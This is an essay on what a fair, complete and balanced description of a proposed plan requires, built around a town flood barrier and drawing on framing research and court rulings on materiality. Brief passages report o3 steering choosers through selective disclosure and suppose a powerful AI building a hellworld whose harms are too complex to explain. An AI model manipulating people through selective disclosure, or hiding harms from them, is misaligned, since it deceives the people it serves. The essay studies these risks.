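The best evidence on complete descriptions comes from DeKay (2026), *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, which gave 1,697 American adults four problems each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. When the certain option was only half stated, as is usual, people took the gamble in 23.8% of choices in the gain version and 47.5% in the loss version. When both options were complete, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Completing the descriptions reduced the gap from about 24 percentage points to 10. Earlier studies had typically found no gap with complete options, but most of them were small.

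In DeKay's preferred model, the remaining effect comes from a difference in tone. People seem to find "400 people will not be saved" milder than "no people will be saved", even after accounting for the numbers, and "200 people will not die" less cheering than "no people will die". If that is right, two descriptions can both be complete and exact and still influence people slightly differently.

On these figures, missing information accounted for more than half of the original effect. That part is easy to fix. A description that gives the number saved should also give the number who die. Similarly, the planning office could write that the barrier will remove "exactly 200 homes and no others", if it knows that. The remaining ten points are harder to explain as a misunderstanding, and under the unanimity rule they could still decide a close vote.

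### Agamemnon's two descriptions

Some philosophers deny that a verdict has to survive a change of description, even when the evaluator knows that both descriptions refer to the same outcome. José Luis Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, defends this position with the story of Agamemnon. The Greek fleet cannot sail for Troy unless Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He knows perfectly well that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Writing o for that outcome, F₁ and F₂ for the two ways of framing it, and A for the alternative, his preferences are:

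**F₁(o) ≻ A ≻ F₂(o)**

Bermúdez calls these preferences quasi-cyclical. They differ from the usual laboratory results because participants in experiments typically haven't noticed that the options are equivalent, and often drop their preference when somebody points it out. Bermúdez argues that people prefer things for reasons, and that some reasons are almost impossible to see except from a particular point of view. Someone trying to judge a complicated decision fairly has to consider it from several points of view, and may reasonably end up with conflicting preferences.

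Kühberger finds this harder to accept for plain equivalents such as "70% success" and "30% failure". It also isn't clear that Agamemnon's two descriptions carry the same information. Saying that he followed Artemis's will leaves out the girl's death, and saying that he murdered his daughter leaves out the goddess and the fleet. A fuller description would include all of these facts, but Agamemnon already knows them and is still torn.

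Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, give what seems a better diagnosis. The demand for the same verdict under equivalent descriptions assumes that the choice of wording conveys no extra information. It also assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the person prefers one or values them exactly equally. Real values are often too coarse for that. Somebody might value a mug at between $5 and $10 without having an exact figure in mind. A choice that varies with the wording then need not be a mistake, provided the person never picks something clearly worse. In other cases, two values conflict and the person has no settled way to rank them. Sher and McKenzie's example is Sartre's young man, torn between looking after his mother and fighting the Nazis.

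A changed verdict can therefore mean that the evaluator's values don't settle the question. The unanimity rule would stop the sacrifice, since Agamemnon rejects it when it is described as murder, but it wouldn't resolve his conflict. If refusing the sacrifice also needed approval under every description, it might fail too.

### A yearly risk and a thirty-year risk

The flood figures are a more ordinary example of the question of equivalence. If p is the yearly chance of a severe flood and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

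| Period | Chance without the barrier | Chance with the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 1% |
| 30 years | 79% | 26% |
| 300 years | more than 99.9% | 95% |

Each row follows from the others by arithmetic, but they give very different impressions. In the yearly figures, a small risk gets smaller. Over thirty years, a probable disaster becomes an unlikely one. Over three hundred years, the barrier hardly seems worth building. Supporters and opponents could each pick a period that suits them without changing the forecast.

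They could also divide the risk by cause. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it better when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains than as working in half of all cases. If easterly storms caused four-fifths of the town's severe floods and the barrier stopped all of those, "the barrier will end severe flooding from easterly storms" would probably sound better than "the barrier will cut the yearly chance from 5% to 1%".

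The yearly and thirty-year figures are equivalent only if flooding in one year is independent of flooding in the others. Suppose engineers see a 10% chance that the gates have a hidden flaw, and the yearly chance of a flood is 10% if they do and practically zero if they don't. Judged today, the chance for any particular year is still 1%. But the chance of at least one flood in thirty years is about 10% instead of 26%, because most of the risk comes from the case where the gates are flawed and floods keep coming. The thirty-year figure can therefore contain information that the yearly one lacks.

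Even when the risk in each year is independent, a resident may learn something from the thirty-year figure. Most people can turn "80% survive" into "20% die" in their heads, but few can work out that 5% a year comes to 79% over thirty years, so they don't really have that information until someone calculates it for them.

Both forms should be admissible, but they should appear together, along with the assumption that connects them:

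> Without the barrier, the chance of at least one severe flood is 5% in any one year and 79% over thirty years. With the barrier, it is 1% in any one year and 26% over thirty years. The thirty-year figures assume that each year is independent of the last.

Some evidence suggests that pairing the two figures helps. In a study that Kühberger describes, the framing effect disappeared when the option with a certain outcome read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Pairing also changes the framing set, because leaflets that give only one figure are no longer admissible and so can't determine the verdict.

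No description could include every equivalent figure, since there is a different one for every number of years. A reasonable rule would require a second form only if it could change the verdict and readers could not easily work it out themselves. The town should also fix the period in advance so that the describer can't choose it. Thirty years, roughly the length of a mortgage, would be defensible, as would the barrier's expected lifetime. The describer could still choose which figure to put first, and comparing versions that state the same facts is a natural way to measure the effect of that kind of emphasis.

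### Displaced or rehoused

Arithmetic doesn't help with words that both describe and evaluate. The planning office might write that 200 households will be "rehoused" because of the barrier, while opponents write that they will be "displaced". Both words can be true of the same move, but "rehoused" suggests a service and "displaced" suggests a harm.

They also hint at different facts. "Rehoused" implies that the families get somewhere else to live, and "displaced" implies that they didn't choose to go. The first step is to replace the word with the facts behind it:

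> The council will buy 200 homes, whether or not the owners agree to sell. It will pay the market price and offer each household a tenancy within five miles.

Supporters and opponents could probably both accept that description as accurate. It is longer than either word, but a reader can judge from it whether the families are being helped or harmed.

A neutral substitute may not always exist. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "brave" thick terms, and disagree about whether what these words describe can be separated from the praise or blame they express. Nobody has a list of plain physical facts that picks out all cruel acts and nothing else. But a description of a single plan only has to report what that plan would do to the people it affects, which is often possible even when a general definition isn't.

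The greater difficulty is that unemotional language also influences people's choices. Bermúdez describes an experiment by Mischel and Baker in which children could have a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. The researchers prompted some children to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and others to think of them as "yummy and chewy". The first group waited 13 minutes on average, and the second waited 5. Calling a family's home a "residential unit" might similarly make its loss easier to accept. Some theories of informed desire hold that a person should imagine the facts vividly as well as know them. By that standard, the driest wording would not be the fairest.

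Where no wording satisfies both sides, the describer can report both wordings, saying that the council calls the move rehousing and the residents' association calls it displacement. This is accurate and lets the evaluator know that some of the people affected object. It shouldn't replace the plain account of the purchase, though, because a reader who sees only the two labels still doesn't know where the families will live. The plain account has no obvious stopping point either, since it could also mention the size of the new homes, the children who would have to change schools, and the neighbours who would no longer live near one another.

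## Which facts a description may not leave out

Nobody can describe a future in full. The children who lose their homes to the barrier might need new schools, the new schools might need a different bus route, and a shop on the old route might then lose customers. A list of two thousand such consequences, at twenty words each, would take nearly three hours to read at 40,000 words, and it would still cover only a small part of what the barrier would do. A complete description therefore has to mean one that leaves out nothing important, and that requires a test of importance.

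Courts have had to devise tests for which facts a description may not leave out, because some shareholders asked to approve mergers and some patients asked to approve treatment later sue over facts nobody told them.

### The reasonable shareholder

In 1969, National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family, then placed five of its nominees on TSC's ten-member board. Later that year, the board proposed selling TSC's assets to National in exchange for National's securities. The two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal, and the shareholders approved it. One shareholder, Northway, sued, arguing that the statement had left out facts about National's control over TSC and about how good the price was.

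In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material only if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected an appeals court's broader definition, which covered any fact a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. It reasoned that almost anything might be important to somebody, so managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

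A shareholder has to show only that the missing fact would have carried real weight in a reasonable person's thinking, not that it would have changed the vote. The Court pointed out that nobody can prove how a vote would have gone, and it preferred to resolve doubts in favour of the voters because management controls what the statement contains.

Under the "total mix" standard, a fact's importance depends on what else the reader knows. The companies had not told shareholders that National's president chaired TSC's board, but they had prominently disclosed National's 34% stake in TSC, its five nominees on TSC's board and their jobs at National. The Court therefore did not think the chairmanship so obviously important that it could rule on the point without a trial. If the companies had left out the stake and the nominees, the Court said, the statement would have been misleading as a matter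 of law.

Context also mattered in the dispute over the price. At the market prices printed in the statement, shareholders would receive securities worth $16.19 for each TSC common share, which was worth $13.25, a premium of 22%. Part of the payment was in warrants, which give the holder a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The bank that had endorsed the deal valued each warrant at $3.50, although the market price was $5.25. The statement didn't mention the lower figure, which would have cut the premium to 2%. The companies replied that the right comparison used prices from early October, before news of the deal had pushed up TSC's shares. On those prices, the premium was 14% even with the lower warrant value. Including the omitted figure would therefore have reduced the premium by either nearly all or about a third, depending on which share prices were used. The Court left the question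 for a trial.

### The particular patient

It is fairly easy to imagine a reasonable shareholder in a merger because shareholders mostly want the same thing, but patients differ more in what they want. The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a diabetic woman who had about a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her about the risk or discuss a caesarean section. The emergency happened, and the baby suffered serious harm.

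The Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. Mrs Montgomery had told her doctor more than once that she was worried about giving birth vaginally.

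According to the UK Supreme Court, a percentage alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because the answer also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefits, and what the alternatives are. The lower courts had concentrated on the chance of a grave injury to the baby, which was about 1 in 500 for nerve damage to the arm and much lower for cerebral palsy or death. The Supreme Court looked at shoulder dystocia itself, which is dangerous and potentially traumatic for the mother even if the baby is unharmed. By defining the event narrowly, the lower courts had made an important risk look negligible. A planning office could do the same by quoting the chance that somebody drowns instead of the chance that the town floods.

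The doctor had withheld the risk because most women who knew about it would choose a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The Court treated her evidence as a strong reason to believe that Mrs Montgomery would have chosen one. If someone leaves out a fact because it would change the listener's decision, that is good evidence that the fact is material. But the reason usually becomes known only after a court has made the person explain the omission.

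For the town, a reasonable-resident test would require the description to cover the flood risk, the homes, the jobs and the harbour. Covering what matters to particular residents would add much more. One resident might have family graves beside the new access road, and another might work nights and sleep next to the pile-driving. A leaflet for the whole town cannot include every such fact without overwhelming its readers. The Court's solution for doctors is a conversation with the patient. It says that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or by routinely collecting a signature.

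A town could copy this by printing the facts that matter to most people and answering questions about the rest. An AI system could answer thousands of residents at once, but to do it well, it would need to learn what each resident knows and values. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, that kind of knowledge let o3 steer choosers by disclosing only some of the facts.

Fitting the description to the reader also makes the standard less predictable. The UK Supreme Court accepted that its test would make lawsuits harder to predict, but thought this tolerable for the sake of protecting patients. The problem is worse under the unanimity rule. If different facts are material for different residents, each has a different framing set, and the describer cannot tell in advance which leaflets are admissible.

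### Events that may never happen

Many of the facts in a description concern things that might not happen. Starting in 1976, Combustion Engineering discussed a merger with Basic, a smaller company. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978, it accepted an offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares after the first denial sued.

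In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that merger talks can be material before the two sides have agreed on a price and a structure. The company had argued that they cannot, because early talks often collapse, but the Court thought investors could understand for themselves that a merger might fall through. For uncertain events, it adopted a test that balances the probability of the event against its magnitude. Being bought out is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so even talks that will probably fail can be material.

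The natural way to decide which risks a description must include is to multiply each one's probability by the loss it would cause. Suppose that building the barrier is certain to close a coastal path for a year, and that it creates a 1-in-1,000 chance that the gates jam in a storm and 500 people drown. The expected number of deaths is 0.5. A rule that ignored every risk below 1% would include the path closure and leave out the drownings, even though the risk of drownings clearly matters more.

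Multiplying probability by harm also works badly for huge but very unlikely disasters. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people has the same expected toll as one certain death, so an imaginative opponent could fill any description with remote catastrophes. The accuracy requirements help prevent this, because anyone who includes such a disaster has to give the model and assumptions behind its probability, and usually there aren't any.

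In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted with approval an advisory committee's warning that nobody can translate materiality into numbers, and it endorsed no formula. It also expressly left aside earnings forecasts and similar projections, so *Basic* is a precedent for weighing uncertain events but doesn't supply a rule for describing distant ones.

### How far downstream

The consequences of a plan depend partly on other people's decisions, and a description can't trace them indefinitely. American courts have disagreed about how far it must go under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to write a detailed environmental impact statement before they approve major projects. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, authorised an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The line would probably lead to more drilling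 in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast. A federal appeals court found that the Board had not examined these effects adequately.

In 2025, all eight Supreme Court justices who took part ruled against the appeals court, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Court held that NEPA did not require the Board to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects separate in time and place from the railway. *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that three of the eight agreed only with the result and gave different reasons. The majority reasoned that NEPA is about the "proposed action" itself and that judges should defer to agencies about which details are relevant (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025).

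*Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* notes that all sides in the case agreed an impact statement need not cover every "but for" consequence, meaning everything that would not have happened without the project. Such a list would never end, because closing a harbour, for example, affects who meets whom, and so eventually which children are born.

Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) argues that the ruling's treatment of causation doesn't fit the statute, which since 2023 has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. That seems a fair complaint, since drilling is a very foreseeable result of a railway built to carry oil. The ruling sets only a minimum, and the American College of Environmental Lawyers' *NEPA, Supreme Court base here. The Eagle (County) has landed* (2025) notes that agencies may still describe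 the effects of other projects.

The justices were partly deciding how closely judges should supervise agencies, which is a different question from what an evaluator needs to know. Suppose a developer will probably build 600 flats on the marsh once the barrier protects it. The flats would be a separate project, with a different owner and planning application. The reasoning in *Seven County* would allow the planning office to leave them out. But a resident who approves the barrier is approving a future that probably includes the flats, and may care more about them than about the harbour.

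A better guide is how much the decision changes the chance of the effect:

**P(flats, if the town builds the barrier) − P(flats, if it does not)**

The flats belong in the description if their probability is 70% with the barrier and 20% without it, because the barrier then adds 50 percentage points. If the probability is 70% either way, the flats are not an effect of the barrier. This comparison, together with the weighing of probability and magnitude in *Basic*, gives a stopping point that doesn't depend on who owns what. An effect that requires three further decisions, each with an even chance of going the right way, has a probability of 12.5%. With six such decisions, the probability is below 2%, and only a very large effect would still deserve a mention.

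### Costs that matter only together

Under a simpler test, a fact is material if adding it to the description would change the verdict. This test fits the unanimity rule, which is defined in terms of verdicts. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to make shareholders meet this test because of the difficulty of proof. The test also has a more serious fault, which remains even when everyone knows exactly how the evaluator would respond.

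Suppose a resident values the flood protection at 10, the lost homes at −4, the lost jobs at −4 and the closed harbour at −3. The resident adds up the values of the effects the description mentions and approves if the total is above zero.

| Costs mentioned alongside the flood protection | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Approve |
| Homes | 6 | Approve |
| Jobs | 6 | Approve |
| Harbour | 7 | Approve |
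| Homes and jobs | 2 | Approve |
| Homes and harbour | 3 | Approve |
| Jobs and harbour | 3 | Approve |
| Homes, jobs and harbour | −1 | Reject |

A resident who knew all three costs would reject the barrier, but would still approve it if the leaflet added only one of them to the benefits. A planning office that tested each fact separately would therefore find all three immaterial and could declare the leaflet complete.

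Whether a fact passes the test depends on what the description already includes. Adding the harbour doesn't change the verdict on a leaflet that mentions only the flood protection, but it reverses the verdict on one that also mentions the homes and the jobs.

If the test instead removes facts one at a time from the full account, it counts all three costs as material but the flood protection, the barrier's whole purpose, as immaterial. Removing any one of the costs turns the rejection into an approval, while removing the flood protection lowers the total from −1 to −11, which is still a rejection. The leaflet that lists only the costs therefore counts as complete. Its readers would reach the same verdict as fully informed residents, but they wouldn't learn how close the decision was. They couldn't see, for example, that redesigning the barrier to keep the harbour open would raise the total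 to 2 and make the plan acceptable.

Testing facts by removing them one at a time also fails when they overlap. Suppose the full account includes the statements that the barrier will remove 200 homes and that it will clear every house on Quay Street and Chapel Row, which are the same 200 homes. The office could omit either statement without much loss, so each is immaterial while the other is present. But if the office omits both, the reader learns nothing about the homes. The facts about National's control of TSC overlapped in a similar way, and the U.S. Supreme Court considered the omissions both separately and together before ruling on them.

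One could instead count a fact as material if it would change the verdict from at least one starting point. All four of the town's facts meet this test, but longer lists cause problems. If each fact can be either in or out, n facts give 2ⁿ possible selections. Twenty facts give 1,048,576, which would take about two years to check at one minute each, without breaks. With so many selections, some will probably leave the total only just above zero, where even a fact as minor as the removal of a park bench could change the verdict. Almost every fact would then be material, and the description would again have to include an overwhelming amount of detail.

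We can also count how often a fact changes the verdict, as political scientists do with votes when they calculate the Banzhaf index of voting power. Assuming that a resident who knows nothing rejects the plan, adding the town's flood protection changes the verdict for seven of the eight possible selections of the other facts. Adding a cost changes it for only one selection. This count is a graded measure, but it is not a good rule for leaving things out, because a describer who dropped every fact that rarely changes the verdict would drop all three costs. It also gives the harbour the same score as the homes, although the resident minds losing the homes more.

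The shareholder test works better on the example than any of these. A reasonable resident would consider the loss of 200 homes important, whatever else the leaflet contained and whichever way the decision went. But the test misses small facts that add up. If the barrier also causes thirty minor nuisances, each worth 0.1, nobody would call any one of them important, but together they matter as much as the harbour.

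Two steps would cover most of this. The describer first includes every fact that would carry real weight by itself. The describer then estimates the combined weight of everything left out and compares it with the margin. If the included facts give a total of 2 and the omitted harms come to 3, the description is incomplete, however small each harm is. One line could repair it:

> The work will also cause about thirty smaller losses, mostly noise and parking. The residents we surveyed minded these losses, taken together, about as much as the closure of the harbour.

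Nobody knows the weights exactly, and they differ between residents, so the estimate would be rough. People also don't simply add the weights together. Losing the harbour might matter much less to someone who already knows that the fishing jobs are going.

### What readers can infer from silence

The law treats silence differently from a half-truth. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored a heavy fuel oil that typically contained about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the International Maritime Organization adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing that regulations had required the company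 to disclose the threat.

The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) that the fraud rule Moab relied on covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. The Court's example of a half-truth is a seller who tells a buyer about two possible new roads near a property but not about a third that might run straight through it. The Court also likens a pure omission to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child saying he had dessert.

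The planning office's first leaflet shows why a ban on half-truths is not enough. The leaflet misleads as a case for the barrier, but the office could reply that it is about flooding, which it describes candidly, and that homes are a separate subject. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth, so it is unclear whether this excuse would work. If it did, a description could omit any awkward fact by omitting its whole subject. American law closes this gap for the registration statements that companies file when they offer securities, by making the companies liable for leaving out anything the rules require. A standard for describing futures similarly needs a list of subjects, fixed in advance, that every description must address.

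Some economic theory suggests that readers could manage without a list of required facts. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that sceptical buyers can force a self-interested seller to reveal everything by treating silence as bad news.

Suppose the barrier will remove 0, 100, 200, 300 or 400 homes, and that residents think these equally likely. The planning office knows the number, can prove it, and wants residents to expect as few losses as possible. If it says nothing, residents might guess the average, 200, so an office with a figure of 0 or 100 would prefer to publish. Residents realise this and take silence to mean 200, 300 or 400, with an average of 300. Now an office with a figure of 200 also prefers to publish. Residents then expect an average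 of 350 from a silent office, so an office with a figure of 300 publishes too. Only an office with a figure of 400 has nothing to gain by publishing, so residents correctly take silence to mean 400.

The argument assumes that residents know the office has the figure and know which way it would like them to err. It also assumes that the office can prove the truth, cannot get away with a lie, and can publish at no cost. Finally, it assumes that everyone follows the reasoning to its end and expects others to do so.

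Relaxing just one of these assumptions greatly weakens the argument. Suppose there is an even chance that the office never counted the homes. Silence might then mean only that the office has no figure, and sensible residents who hear nothing should expect about 243 homes to be lost. An office that counted 300 or 400 does better by keeping quiet, and residents can't tell it from one that never counted.

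People also fail to infer enough from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, gave one player a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The player could reveal the number truthfully or stay silent, and a second player then guessed it. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high guess, whatever the number was. In theory, the guesser should always take silence to mean 1. In the experiment, players revealed high numbers but often withheld lower ones, and those who stayed silent had accurate expectations, on average, of what the guessers would say. The guessers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Residents of a town that votes once on a flood barrier don't get that feedback.

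However well people reason, they can't infer anything from an omission they haven't noticed. Residents who know that barriers displace people will wonder why a leaflet about one doesn't mention homes, but few would wonder why it doesn't mention the salt marsh behind the town, which might dry out without the tides. Someone writing a rival description could point out the omission, if anyone has the time and money to look for it.

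How people interpret silence also depends on disclosure customs. The U.S. Supreme Court in *Basic* noted that "no comment" could amount to an admission if companies truthfully denied false rumours and declined to comment only on true ones. Where disclosure is compulsory, people may instead take silence to mean there is nothing to report. Moab argued that investors know companies must report threatening trends, so a report that mentions none gives the impression that none exist. The Court rejected this as a reading of the fraud rule, but it is quite plausible as an account of how people read official documents. Some residents would take a blank under "homes lost" as a bad sign, and others would assume the answer was zero. A simple remedy is to require the describer to write a figure, "none" or "we do not know" for each subject on the list.

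### Worlds that are bad in ways nobody can describe

All these tests apply only to facts that somebody can state. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong considers a future whose faults nobody could explain. A "hellworld" is a world of very low value by human standards, though it might look good on the surface, perhaps irresistibly good.

Armstrong thinks that a hellworld whose bad parts can't be explained to a person must be possible. Only a finite set of things can be described to a person, and a much smaller set can be described without fundamentally changing the person's values. When a commenter questioned the second claim, Armstrong asked whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture and come out with the same values. There is no reason to suppose that every world outside the describable set is good. A powerful AI system trying to build a hellworld could make the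 bad parts too complicated to explain.

Armstrong then supposes that people are helped by a trustworthy AI system that always speaks in ways that improve their understanding. He argues that even if the system could not describe the hellworld, it could summarise what was wrong with it. Calling a world bad by human values requires some procedure for establishing what those values are. The procedure might look for values that stay constant, combine conflicting ones, or work out what people would want after more thought. The system could then name the value that the world violates and the step in the procedure that produced that value. If nobody could ever summarise the violation, even at this level, Armstrong doubts that it would make sense to call it a violation of human values.

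One commenter objected that a world is its own best model, so nobody inside it could describe it fully, and suggested that a good summary should work like a mathematical proof, picking out the information that shows the conclusion is true so that the listener doesn't have to trust the speaker. Another compared the problem to Gödel's theorem, which says that some true statements can't be proved within a given formal system, and added that someone can know a work of art is bad without being able to say why in formal language. Armstrong replied that this was the worry behind the post. When the same commenter imagined a world that looks like ours but in which animals and people who cannot speak suffer infinitely more than anyone ever has on Earth, Armstrong pointed out that the commenter had just described that world.

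The reply shows why examples are so hard to find, and it slightly favours Armstrong. But his argument establishes less than an evaluator would want. The town's thirty small nuisances are a mild case of a harm that no single fact reveals, and one line about their total is enough to convey it. If a future contained a million interacting harms, a trustworthy system might still report that together they outweigh the benefits by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator would have to take the system's word for this, because reading more of the description would not let them check it.

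A warning such as "this future would slowly destroy something you value, in a way we cannot fully explain" leaves out nearly every material fact. If the standard excludes such warnings, it excludes the one description that could stop a hellworld. But if it allows them, the unanimity rule lets anyone veto any plan with the same sentence. Allowing them only from a describer known to be trustworthy would solve the problem, but Armstrong is very sceptical that AI systems can be made that trustworthy, and thinks that anyone who managed it would probably have already solved the problem of building safe AI.

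### Qualifications lost in summaries

AI systems already write summaries for people who will never see the original material, and the facts they leave out include the limits on a claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the texts supported. For example, a text might report that a drug helped the patients in one trial, while its summary says that the drug helps patients.

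Most of the models overgeneralised, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people. Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, if 10% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, about 35% of the models' summaries would have.

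Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so a reader couldn't assume that progress would fix the problem. But all ten models have since been superseded, and the figures are not estimates for current models. The study also covered science, where authors usually state their qualifications in the text, whereas a summariser of a planning document may have to recognise a qualification in an appendix or a table footnote.

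Leaving out the range around an estimate can change whether a resident approves. In its careful statement about flooding, the planning office put the yearly chance of a severe flood with the barrier at about 1%, and added that other reasonable assumptions gave between 0.5% and 3%. A one-line summary would probably keep the 1% and drop the range. The barrier lowers the yearly risk by four percentage points if the 1% figure is right, but by only two if the chance is 3%. If the resident in the table values protection in proportion to the reduction, the benefit then falls from 10 to 5, and the homes and jobs are enough to make the resident reject the barrier, without counting the harbour.

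A qualification that can halve the main benefit is material under any of the courts' tests. It is also easier to protect from omission than most material facts, because it is already written down. The planning office could number the qualifications in its full report and require anyone who summarizes the report to include each one or note that it was left out. A clerk could check this in a few minutes, but would not notice a qualification that the engineers had left out of the full report.

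## What balanced emphasis requires

A leaflet could state every material fact plainly and accurately and still push most of its readers towards one verdict. If the planning office printed the flood figures and their range in large type on the front, and put the 200 homes, the jobs, the harbour and the thirty smaller losses in a grey column on the back, many residents would vote with only the flood figures in mind.

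The office has several ways to do this without changing a fact. It can choose what comes first, knowing that some residents will read only the first page. It can give the gates three paragraphs and a diagram, and the homes one line. It can tell the story of a family wading out of a flooded kitchen, and report the demolitions as a number. It can also choose which years to cover. The town would lose the homes in the first year and be protected for many decades, so a leaflet about the next three years would mostly describe demolition, while one covering the lifetimes of today's children would mostly describe dry streets.

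### Facts known and facts in mind

In standard rational choice theory, a person has a fixed ranking of outcomes, and only new information about which outcomes are likely can change their choice. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, derive the ranking from something more basic. At any moment, a person focuses on only some properties of the options. These are the "motivationally salient" properties, and together they form a set M. The person also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same when the focus shifts. For any options x and y:

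**The person likes x at least as much as y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ranks at least as high as {properties in M that y has}.**

Their example is someone choosing between cakes who ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. Offered a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet, this person takes the healthy one when thinking about both properties or only about health, and the sweet one when thinking only about sweetness. The person's knowledge of the cakes and underlying values are the same in each case.

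For example, the resident valued flood protection at 10, the homes at −4, the jobs at −4 and the harbour at −3. Leaving things as they are has none of these effects, so it scores zero. When the resident considers all four effects, the barrier scores −1 and the resident rejects it. If the resident overlooks any one of the negative effects, the total rises above zero and the resident approves. If the resident considers only the homes, they reject the barrier without weighing the floods.

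When the office left costs out of the leaflet, the resident approved out of ignorance. Here the resident has read about every cost and could list them all if asked, but approves because one of them didn't come to mind.

To show that their model makes testable predictions, Dietrich and List try out the hypothesis that nobody can have more than three properties in mind at once. If that were true of this resident, no leaflet could produce the verdict that takes all four into account. Any three that include flood protection would lead to approval, with totals of 2 or 3, while the three costs alone would lead to rejection, with a total of −11. The leaflet's layout would therefore determine the verdict, even if the text were complete. A resident could get round the limit by writing down a score for each effect and adding them up, but few people read leaflets that way.

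Drawing attention to one property can also make people overlook another. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, which suggested that people who think about the payment may forget the good they are doing. Similarly, a leaflet that opens with the compensation for homeowners might lead readers to think about house prices and overlook the loss of a neighbourhood.

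Facts that are true whatever the town decides can matter too. Dietrich and List prove that, provided the overlap between any two possible states of mind is itself a possible state, preferences follow their formula exactly when two conditions hold. The person must be indifferent between options that have the same salient properties, and drawing attention to a property that neither option has must not change the person's preference. They don't require the same of a property that both options have, because it may affect how much something else matters. Suppose most of the town's residents are over seventy. That is true with or without the barrier, but a leaflet that opens with this fact could reasonably make flood protection count for more, since old people find it harder to escape a flood. A describer therefore has to watch the emphasis in the background section as well as in the list of benefits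 and drawbacks.

Dietrich and List treat the framing of a decision as part of its context and leave it to psychologists to find out which properties each context makes salient, so their model doesn't predict which facts a given layout will bring to mind. They also allow for a comparison between the properties a person focuses on and those the person ought to focus on. In these terms, a balanced description would bring the right properties to mind. But moral theories disagree about which properties those are, and the model doesn't favor any of these theories. A describer who wants a usable rule therefore needs some measure of balance that doesn't depend on resolving that disagreement.

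### Equal space

Equal space is the easiest measure to check, because anyone can count words. If the case for the barrier gets 200 words, so does the case against it.

Giving both sides equal space works tolerably well when they are about equally strong, but otherwise it makes the weaker side look stronger than it is. Suppose that a different barrier would protect the town just as well, and that its only drawback was blocking the view from one bench. The describer would have to write 200 words about the bench, and a reader who saw two columns of the same length would naturally assume the decision was close.

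Giving each side equal space also ignores that some facts take more words to explain than others. "The barrier will remove 200 homes" takes six words, and most people understand it at once. The flood figures need a period, a range and some assumptions, and these details would use up most of their side's space. Some facts also don't belong to one side. Building the barrier might bring 300 construction workers to the town for four years, which would be good for the pubs but bad for anyone looking for a flat.

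### Space in proportion to importance

A more natural measure gives each fact prominence in proportion to its importance. If wᵢ is the value that the evaluator places on effect i, positive or negative, the effect's share of the leaflet would be:

**share of effect i = |wᵢ| ÷ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)**

For the resident who values flood protection at 10, the values add up to 21 if we ignore their signs. A 210-word leaflet would therefore have 100 words on flood protection, 40 on the homes, 40 on the jobs and 30 on the harbour.

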